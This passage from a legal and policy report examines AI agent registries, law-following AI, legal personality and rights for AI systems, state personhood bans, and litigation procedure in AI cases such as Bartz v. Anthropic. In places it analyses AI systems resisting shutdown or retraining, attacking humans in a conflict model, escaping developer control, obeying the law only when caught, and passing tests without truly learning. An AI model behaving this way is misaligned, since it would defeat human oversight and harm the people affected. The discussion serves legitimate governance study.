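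California also bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, a rule the Hugging Face plaintiffs invoke. But a plaintiff can use any of these rules only if it can name a defendant, and the lamp maker can't.

### A register of agents

Hadfield proposes requiring AI agents to register, as companies do. Each agent would need a lasting, traceable public identity. If a legislature made users or developers liable for whatever their agents did, the register would link each agent to a person or business that could answer for it.

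People who trade with agents would be legally required to check the register. The lamp maker would look up the agent before starting work and refuse the order if the agent was not registered. If an agent broke the law, or its training did not meet legal requirements, officials could revoke its registration. The program could keep running, but it would earn very little because everyone who checked would stop dealing with it. Hadfield therefore calls registration a form of "off-switch".

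The register would give the lamp maker a name, but the lamp maker might still not recover its money. A dishonest user could register through a company with an empty bank account, so officials would have to check identities, and perhaps assets. The register would help victims of hacking less. The Ohio hospital never agreed to deal with the agent that broke into its network and had no chance to look it up. Requiring cloud companies to check the register might still make it harder for an escaped agent to rent computers, though the agent could steal computing power instead.

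Officials would also have to decide what counts as one agent. If a user runs 1,000 copies for an hour each, a single entry for the user is enough for a lawsuit. But unless each copy had its own number, officials could stop one faulty copy only by revoking the entry for all 1,000.

Software companies have already built some of the technology. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, the Agent2Agent Protocol lets them exchange messages, and other systems check their permissions. According to Blycha and colleagues, these systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

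Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Before the system acted, software would check the planned act against machine-readable terms and the law then in force, and the responsible party could withdraw the system's authority. This goes well beyond Hadfield's register and requires software to apply the law correctly in the middle of a transaction. They list testing in practice among their open questions. A simple register could start sooner. Hadfield notes that private groups could run registers for their own members, but only a public one would cover people who had never joined.

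### Agents that obey the law

Registration mostly helps after something has gone wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes to make agents refuse illegal orders in the first place. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and would require developers to design agents that comply. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them.

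They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their users. A henchman behaves like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because speeding isn't worth the risk of being caught. Holding users liable makes a henchman more cautious but gives it no reason to avoid crimes that nobody will detect.

The proposal to make AI agents follow the law is most persuasive for agents used by government. An official who wants to spy on a political opponent currently needs staff who are willing to help, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. AI agents might all comply. Lawsuits offer weak protection because legal immunities often shield officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before a government could use it, but they are less sure about requiring this elsewhere.

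The proposal also leaves open exactly which laws agents must follow, though it gives priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law. That priority would help the hospital, since breaking into its network is a crime, but it might not help the lamp maker, because the law generally lets a buyer break a contract and pay damages. The proposal also depends on knowing whether the training has worked. Cotra's warning that a model may have learned only to pass its tests applies to obeying the law as much as to any other goal.

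### Legal personality without moral status

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties but not legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. Legal personality doesn't depend on the ability to suffer. Companies have it without having feelings, and in 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a person entitled to challenge her confinement, even though elephants can suffer.

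*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional legal personality of companies from the non-fictional kind that humans have. A legislature can make the fictional kind as narrow as it likes. It could let an AI agent own a bank account and defend a lawsuit without letting the agent vote or marry, and without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will need legal personality for AI agents if the agents become common. Towns and voluntary associations had legal personality in ancient Rome, and companies acquired it partly because tracing every transaction to the individuals behind it was expensive. Suppose a supplier has a $3,000 claim against an agent funded by five investors in three countries. If finding the investors would cost $10,000, the supplier would drop the claim. If the agent had $50,000 of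 its own and could be sued directly, the supplier would need only its registration number to identify the defendant. Hadfield adds that such agents would need assets or insurance to meet claims, and that the law could regulate their relationship with users and developers.

An ordinary company could already provide much of this. The investors could put the $50,000 in a limited company and make it the party to every contract. The supplier could then collect from the company's account and question its human directors under oath. So the case for a new kind of legal person is strongest for agents that no human supervises, which are also the ones that worry people most.

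An AI agent with legal personality would still need an injury to sue in federal court. If it could own property, losing that property would probably count. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit in the name of the world's whales and dolphins. But it said that Article III did not prevent Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name, any more than it prevented suits in the name of a company or a ship. The same reasoning would seem to let Congress authorise suits by AI systems.

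### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that rights for AI systems would protect humans. They consider systems of roughly human ability or somewhat above, with goals that partly conflict with ours. Under current law a developer owns such a system and has every reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein give this conflict illustrative payoffs:

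| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. A contract not to attack would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it if either side broke it.

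Courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each will have earned 5,001, more than either could gain from a successful attack. The system would also need property rights, or someone could take whatever it earned. And it would need the right to sue over torts, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Companies already have all these rights and also pursue their own goals.

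Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well as a starting point. Humans would lose whatever the AI system gained from it, so the system would doubt that humans would respect the right for long. Trade makes both sides richer, which gives humans a selfish reason to keep their word.

The calculation ignores discounting, which gives less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is still less than a successful attack. At 0.05%, the series is worth 6,000, which is more than the attack. A risk that trading will stop has a similar effect. The argument therefore works best when trades are frequent and neither side expects them to end soon. An AI system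 that expected to need nothing from humans in five years would have much less reason to trade rather than attack.

Salib and Goldstein reply that humans could remain useful for a long time, even to systems that do every job better. Such a system might pay people to maintain its data centres because its own time was worth more elsewhere. They accept that this would fail if, for example, humans needed electricity that the system valued more than their work. They also accept that trade doesn't guarantee peace in their model, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Peace therefore depends on each side trusting the other.

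They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is weak evidence about AI, because neither group could copy itself or improve its own intelligence. Trade also has a mixed record among humans, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

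Other proposals would give AI systems stronger rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights and the computing resources it needs, and that nobody should be able to take them away. That would make it very hard for a court to order a dangerous system shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to avoid this conflict by allowing shutdowns that follow due process and balance the system's rights against those of humans. Since a paused system can usually restart unharmed, a court could allow an emergency pause before holding a hearing. This is a sensible compromise if the off-switch works, but it may not work on a system that has escaped its developer's control.

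### Shields, wealth and copies

A more immediate danger is that companies would use legal personality to avoid paying for harm. A developer could make each risky agent a separate legal person with $10,000 in assets, much as the taxi owner in *Walkovszky* split his cabs among ten companies. The hospital would then win a $5 million judgment against an agent with only $10,000. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring minimum assets or insurance, or by keeping the developer liable as well. Either rule would make legal personality less attractive to developers.

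In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it would let manufacturers avoid liability. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

AI systems that own property could also become rich. Like a company, an AI system could last indefinitely, but a company's profits eventually reach human shareholders, whereas an AI system could spend everything on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern. They would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would make them keep records of how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could bring,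 since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They point out that property makes fines possible, whereas a system that owns nothing and already expects to be switched off has little to lose.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This depends heavily on their assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights, since rights can't make a certain conflict more likely. Someone who thinks conflict is unlikely could reasonably fear that rights would give AI systems the means to start one. Rights could also make a later conflict harder for humans to win. Suppose rights cut the chance of conflict from 40% to 20%, but raised humans' chance of losing it from 30% to 80%. The overall chance of losing would rise from 12% to 16%. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that delay could make a conflict worse, and rely on their proposed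 duties to prevent it.

Enforcing those duties is difficult when software can copy itself. Deleting an agent is a weak punishment if an identical copy is running in another country, and a fine achieves little if the copies have already moved the money. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals may act as a single decision-maker, in which case a fine on one would matter to all of them. They don't settle how the law should tell one AI system from another. Punishing every copy of a model could shut down thousands of agents doing harmless work for other users, but punishing only the copy that broke the law would give the others little reason to behave differently.

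### Laws that deny AI personality

Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and applied it to animals and the environment as well as AI. North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI, land, plants, the weather and astronomical objects, among other things. In April 2026, Tennessee's legislature excluded AI, software and machines from the legal definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

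Other states have considered bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists it on the Senate's calendar in April. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), an Ohio bill would prevent AI systems from owning property, running a company, marrying or bearing liability, and would make their users liable instead. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to establish that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's September report, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

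Many bill sponsors worry about accountability. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) says the bill is meant to stop people from using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

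These laws make it harder to avoid liability by using an AI system, but they don't identify the person behind an agent. Ohio's bill would make the lamp maker's customer liable without helping the lamp maker find that customer. A broad ban could also obstruct other safety measures. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personality as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or any other legal person, so a court might decide that Utah's ban also prevents state bodies from imposing duties directly on AI agents, which O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Registration would avoid this problem if each entry led to a human or a company.

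Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that none of the laws expires or requires a review as the science develops. He suggests adding a ten-year limit, or a review if a body such as the National Academies reports a major change in the evidence. A legislature can repeal its own law at any time, but a deadline would force it to reconsider the question. A deadline would also suit supporters of limited personality, because their case depends on how AI agents behave in markets that barely exist yet.

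Courts have dealt mostly with narrower questions. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to name an AI system as the inventor on patent applications and as the author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another held that US copyright law requires a human author. Both courts were interpreting statutes, and neither decided whether a legislature could let an AI system own property or make contracts.

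Utah's law faces a more direct challenge from the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group mainly concerned with animals. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the ban is vague and unconstitutionally stops judges from deciding who counts as a legal person. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The case was still pending in June 2026.

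## Proof and procedure: time limits, disclosure, class actions and arbitration

Utah wants a court to end the Nonhuman Rights Project's case without ruling on whether the state may deny legal personality to AI. Many defendants similarly seek dismissal over a deadline, a badly drafted complaint or an arbitration clause, so that the court doesn't have to decide whether they did anything wrong. Legislators and judges developed these rules for car crashes, unpaid debts and broken contracts, and courts now use them to decide some of the largest AI cases.

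### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. He wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure undone and $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

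A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so Musk's claim is timely only if that period began in August 2021 or later. OpenAI argued that it began earlier, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the company set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits, or at least that he did not know of it until then.

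OpenAI twice asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that she refused because the two sides disagreed about the facts, which made it a question for a jury. Nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's founding, its board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023, and whether Musk had tried to take control. On 18 May 2026, they decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late. Because that was the first question on the verdict form, they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge was already hearing an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted with the verdict.

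The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An appeal would be difficult because the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that she had explained the law wrongly.

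OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt denied that the decision was a technicality and said Musk had kept his claims in reserve to use as a weapon against a competitor. A plaintiff who can wait indefinitely can sue when it will do the most damage, which is a good reason to have deadlines. But the people OpenAI's charity is meant to benefit, "all of humanity", had no control over when Musk filed. Fortunately for them, his delay did not affect the separate powers of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had already used those powers to bargain over OpenAI's restructuring.

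Deadlines are harder to defend when nobody could have noticed the harm in time. If a model starts to corrupt a hospital's records in 2027 and the hospital finds out in 2039, a time limit that runs from discovery would still allow a claim, but some states also have an absolute cut-off that runs from the sale of a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has both kinds of limit. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but they lose that right ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, which could help people harmed by software that changes every few months, though they would still need old logs that the company may have deleted.

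A plaintiff can also sue in time but raise the right argument too late. Anonymous programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of their case. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court did so because the programmers had not made it clear enough that they wanted to sue over what went into the AI. Three writers sued another developer over what went into its model, and they had better evidence of how the developer had obtained it. They reached the largest copyright settlement in American history.

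### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training models on the books was fair use, copying that the law allows without permission. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

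Less than a month later, in July 2025, Alsup allowed the writers to bring a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. To certify a class for damages, a federal judge must find, among other things, that the members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones and that a class action is better than separate lawsuits. The result binds every member who does not opt out.

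The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) certified a class covering books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had also downloaded the libraries' catalogues, which listed titles, authors and ISBNs, so the writers could identify the books it had taken. Judge Alsup refused to include a third collection, Books3, because its only catalogue was its file names, and some of those were unhelpful, such as "math". An author's inclusion in the class therefore depended partly on the quality of the pirate collections' records. Alsup also refused to certify a class for the scanned books, since his earlier ruling had removed most of that claim.

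The class included only books that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Those owners can claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. A court can award from $750 to $30,000 for each work, up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, and as little as $200 if the copier reasonably believed it was lawful.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, saying it put "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). On 25 August 2025, before the appeals court ruled and about three months before the trial date, the company agreed to settle. It would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, and destroy its pirated copies.

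The class action, the piracy and the statutory damages were all necessary for the result. The table changes one of these at a time. The $15 loss per book is an invented figure.

| What changes | The most Anthropic could have owed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $72.4 billion |
| No class, only the three writers' six pirated books | $900,000 |
| No statutory damages, and a loss of $15 per book | $7.2 million |
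| No piracy, only training on books that Anthropic had bought | $0 |

The second row exaggerates the effect of certification, because other owners could have sued separately. Bloomsbury, a publisher quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), has 14,087 titles in the settlement and could have demanded up to $2.1 billion on its own. About 100 authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately. Certification probably made the most difference to authors with one or two books, who could not easily have paid for a lawsuit against Anthropic.

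The maximum was also very unlikely. A jury would have had to find wilful copying and award the full amount for every book, and a judge might then have reduced the total as unconstitutionally large. At $750 a book, Anthropic would have owed $362 million. But even a 2.1% chance of the maximum has an expected cost of about $1.5 billion, and the company might not have survived the maximum award.

### Pressure to settle

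Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work widely read, asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class. It argued that the threat of ruin would force Anthropic to settle, leaving important questions about AI and copyright unanswered. Anthropic did settle. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* contrasts the ruling in *Bartz* with one in a similar case against Meta, where another judge treated downloads from pirate libraries as part of training, which he found to be fair use on the evidence in that case. An appeal in *Bartz* might have decided which approach was right, at least in the western states.

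Some critics overstated the threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Bartz v. Anthropic* put the possible damages at up to $1 trillion, about 14 times the $72 billion maximum for the books that ended up on the list. Anthropic (2025) told the court that the class probably numbered in the millions, but duplicates and the registration requirement greatly reduced it. Still, Anthropic could have bought the books for a tiny fraction of $72 billion. Congress could limit the total without abolishing class actions, as it did in a consumer-lending law that caps statutory damages for a class at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

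Class members seem to have valued the deal. By April 2026 they had claimed 91.3% of the books, whereas by some estimates fewer than 10% of people take part in a typical class settlement. Owners of only 1,802 books validly opted out on time. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who took over the case, approved the settlement in July 2026 in *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The lawyers asked for $187.5 million, nearly seven times their normal hourly bill. She considered that a windfall and awarded them about $101.6 million. Other law firms have appealed over the fees, and in late August a class member appealed over several other terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books. That appeal could delay payment.

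The settlement does little to restrict AI development. Anthropic may continue training models on books it buys. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but can still sue over its models' outputs. Other developers learned that they should buy their books and roughly how much they might have to pay if they don't.

### When many people have the same claim

Legal scholarship from 2026 describes two opposing effects of AI on class actions. One is that victims have more in common when a single system replaces many human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, partly because thousands of local managers had made the decisions. If one AI system had set every woman's pay, the women could have pointed to a single cause. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin let job applicants over 40 pursue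 age-discrimination claims as a group against Workday over its screening software, although each applicant had to choose to join.

AI can also make each person's experience different, because a chatbot may mislead each customer in a different way, while a false statement on a web page is the same for everyone who reads it. The suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT are before one California judge, but they remain separate cases because each family has to prove what messages the chatbot produced and what effect they had.

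Lawmakers can influence which effect is stronger through how they word the substantive rule. A claim that a developer released a model without a required test would raise the same question for everyone, unlike a claim that the model's advice caused a particular injury. A seemingly minor choice of wording may therefore determine whether anyone can afford to enforce the rule.

A class action could also help when harm can be proved only for a group. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard would have prevented half of all accidents, but no single victim could prove that its absence caused their accident. Suppose 100 hospitals each lost $5 million in such accidents. Statistics would show that the missing safeguard had caused about $250 million of the $500 million in losses, although nobody could tell which hospitals would have been spared. A court could order the developer to pay $250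 million and give each hospital half its loss. American courts are wary of using statistics this way. In *Dukes* the Supreme Court rejected what it called "Trial by Formula", though in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) it let meat workers use an average to prove how long they spent putting on protective gear. A legislature that wanted group remedies for AI accidents would probably have to authorise them explicitly.

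### Getting documents out of a company

Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's library comes from discovery, in which the writers' lawyers obtained hundreds of thousands of pages. The pages show that Dario Amodei wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully, and that a colleague greeted a new pirate collection with "zlibrary my beloved".

Musk's trial also put a lot of evidence on the record. His lawyers obtained a journal from OpenAI's early days in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman put his stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, and that two former directors explained why they had fired Altman. Zico Kolter's evidence about OpenAI's safety committee came from the same lawsuit. If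 Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed the case in 2024, she would have avoided a three-week trial, but regulators and journalists would not have had this evidence.

Most cases reveal much less, because they settle before trial. Trade secrets can be obtained in discovery, but a judge can restrict access to them, often to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. A safety researcher who joins a case as an expert might therefore learn of a dangerous flaw and be forbidden to warn anyone. Since 1990, Florida has prohibited its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. A similar rule for AI could let judges protect a model's design while releasing evidence that it had escaped a test.

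Discovery can also intrude on people who have no part in a lawsuit. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case. OpenAI objected that almost none of them were relevant to the dispute. Competitors may want documents for reasons beyond the lawsuit. SpaceXAI accused Apple and OpenAI of breaking antitrust law by building ChatGPT into the iPhone, and later settled with Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* describes the emergency motion OpenAI then filed to see the terms. The terms may help OpenAI's defence, but they could also be commercially useful.

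Legislatures can require companies to disclose information even when no one has sued. A California law requires AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, as the company was then called, challenged the law, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block the law and that the state asked the Ninth Circuit to do the same.

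Some regulators can demand documents before they accuse anyone. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. If a company refuses, the commission must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company does not face an automatic fine. Judges generally enforce demands that are specific enough and relevant to something the agency may investigate.

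The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can request a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. If the answers are incomplete or misleading, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and ask for the source code.

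These powers are quicker than discovery and don't depend on an injured person with a lawyer. But what officials learn usually stays confidential, so it may not help a victim to sue. Officials also have to know what to ask for, and they can't request the logs from the day of a near miss they never heard about.

### Who has to prove what

Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic had to prove it in *Bartz*. The company argued that it had needed the pirated books for training, but it resisted saying which ones it had used and took back a spreadsheet it had already given the writers. Judge Alsup held the missing information against Anthropic. If the writers had carried the burden of proof, it would have weakened their case instead.

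The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this idea to defective products, including software. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them, but the directive makes each of these easier to prove.

Suppose a woman in Munich uses an insulin pump controlled by AI, and it gives her a dangerous dose. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose what it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the pump was defective if any of the following is true:

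- The maker fails to hand over relevant evidence.
- The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

If the pump was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. She may still be unable to prove her case if the maker hands over everything but no expert can explain what the software did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive requires the court to presume a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. This would be a major change in Germany, where judges must normally be convinced of a fact, which requires much more than a 51% probability. It would matter less in an American court, where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not".

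The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good logs and build systems whose decisions it can explain. A careful company may still have to pay for an injury its product did not cause, because nobody can explain the model's behaviour. But someone must bear that loss, and the company can do more than the patient to make the model's behaviour explainable.

The directive would not help the hospital in Munich. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used only for work. The directive also does not cover an applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her age, since it does not recognise discrimination alone as damage.

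In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have helped in some of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The victim would still have had to prove the fault, or rely on a presumption of fault that arose when the defendant ignored a disclosure order.

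The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a directive would have left each country to write its own version. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies would now face 27 different national systems anyway. Voss has the better argument, because withdrawing a proposal doesn't make national laws more alike. The hospital in Munich still has to rely on German law, which doesn't apply to a hospital in Milan.

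### Arbitration

Many contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is usually quicker, has little discovery, allows almost no appeal and often takes place in private. American companies commonly add a class waiver, in which customers agree to bring claims only as individuals. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms for American users contained both an arbitration clause and a class waiver, though new users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days.

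The Supreme Court has enforced such clauses even when they make a claim not worth pursuing. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Court upheld a waiver that California law would have struck down, in a case brought by a couple who had paid $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), it enforced a waiver against a restaurant that could recover at most $38,549 on its antitrust claim, although the economic evidence needed to prove the claim would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars.

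A class waiver could seriously weaken the antitrust suit over the alleged agreement to slow AI development. The $360 million in the earlier example is only $36 per subscriber, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over that. If OpenAI still has the clause and a judge enforces it, the company may never have to defend itself in court against its subscribers' claims.

Companies have also used these clauses in cases about serious injury. A mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son accepted when he was 15, and had argued that it owed at most $100. The law often lets minors cancel contracts, so the argument may fail, but it can delay a family's case by months.

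People whose contracts bar class actions can partly get around the bar by filing many individual arbitration claims at once. In 2019 more than 5,000 couriers did this against the delivery company DoorDash, whose contract required it to pay most of the fees. DoorDash objected to the bill of about $9.5 million and proposed a class settlement instead. In February 2020 Judge Alsup, who later heard *Bartz*, ordered it to arbitrate with each courier. Companies have since rewritten their clauses so that arbitrators hear such claims in batches.

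These clauses mainly protect companies from claims by their customers. European consumers are in a stronger position because EU law treats clauses that force them into arbitration as potentially unfair, and approved organisations can sue on behalf of large groups of consumers.

### Is procedure neutral?

On paper, each of these rules applies equally to both sides. Even Musk, a billionaire, missed a deadline. But in 1974 the American law professor Marc Galanter argued that the same rules still tend to favour those who go to court often. They can write the contracts, hire specialists, and lobby for rules that favour them. They can also settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to set a useful precedent.

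AI developers are in this position, and some of their behaviour fits the theory. Character Technologies and Google settled with Megan Garcia before an appeal court could decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* ended the risk that an appeal would overturn the ruling in its favour on training. Garcia and the three writers who sued Anthropic had to consider only their own cases.

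But the theory doesn't fit every rule. Class actions give people with small claims some of the same advantages, including experienced lawyers who can wait years to be paid. They also help defendants, who can end hundreds of thousands of claims with one payment. Discovery favours whichever side knows less, and in a suit against an AI developer that is nearly always the plaintiff. Presumptions about missing evidence favour victims, but they also favour large companies over small ones, because a start-up may not be able to afford to keep years of records. Arbitration clauses have the clearest bias, since one side writes them and few customers read them.

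Exceptions to deadlines can reduce the unfairness. In the *Bartz* settlement, Martínez-Olguín refused a late opt-out request from an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, who had received notices and filed more than four months after the deadline. She accepted one from Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, could not read the English notice, heard about the case one day after the deadline and then had a stroke.

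The case for keeping most of the limits is also strong. Witnesses forget, staff leave and companies delete old files, so a court that hears a claim 15 years late is more likely to get it wrong. People also need to know when a dispute is over. An investor can't easily value a developer that might owe billions for something it did a decade ago. The writers' lawyers in *Bartz* expected to spend over 34,000 hours on a case that never reached trial, and engineers who have to answer questions under oath have less time for other work, which may include safety.

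In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so even a weak claim can be expensive to defeat. In June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets by hiring its staff. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. She did not let xAI amend it again. OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). OpenAI can absorb that cost, but a small safety organisation that a developer sued for defamation might have to close.

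Early dismissal works well when a plaintiff could have found the necessary facts without the defendant's help, but badly when only the defendant has them. A judge can reduce this problem by first allowing limited discovery on the one fact that would decide whether the case should continue. For the Ohio hospital, that fact might be whose agent entered its network. The developer could produce the log showing this in a day, and if the agent belonged to someone else, the case against the developer could end that week.

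## Court orders that stop development, and the speed of courts

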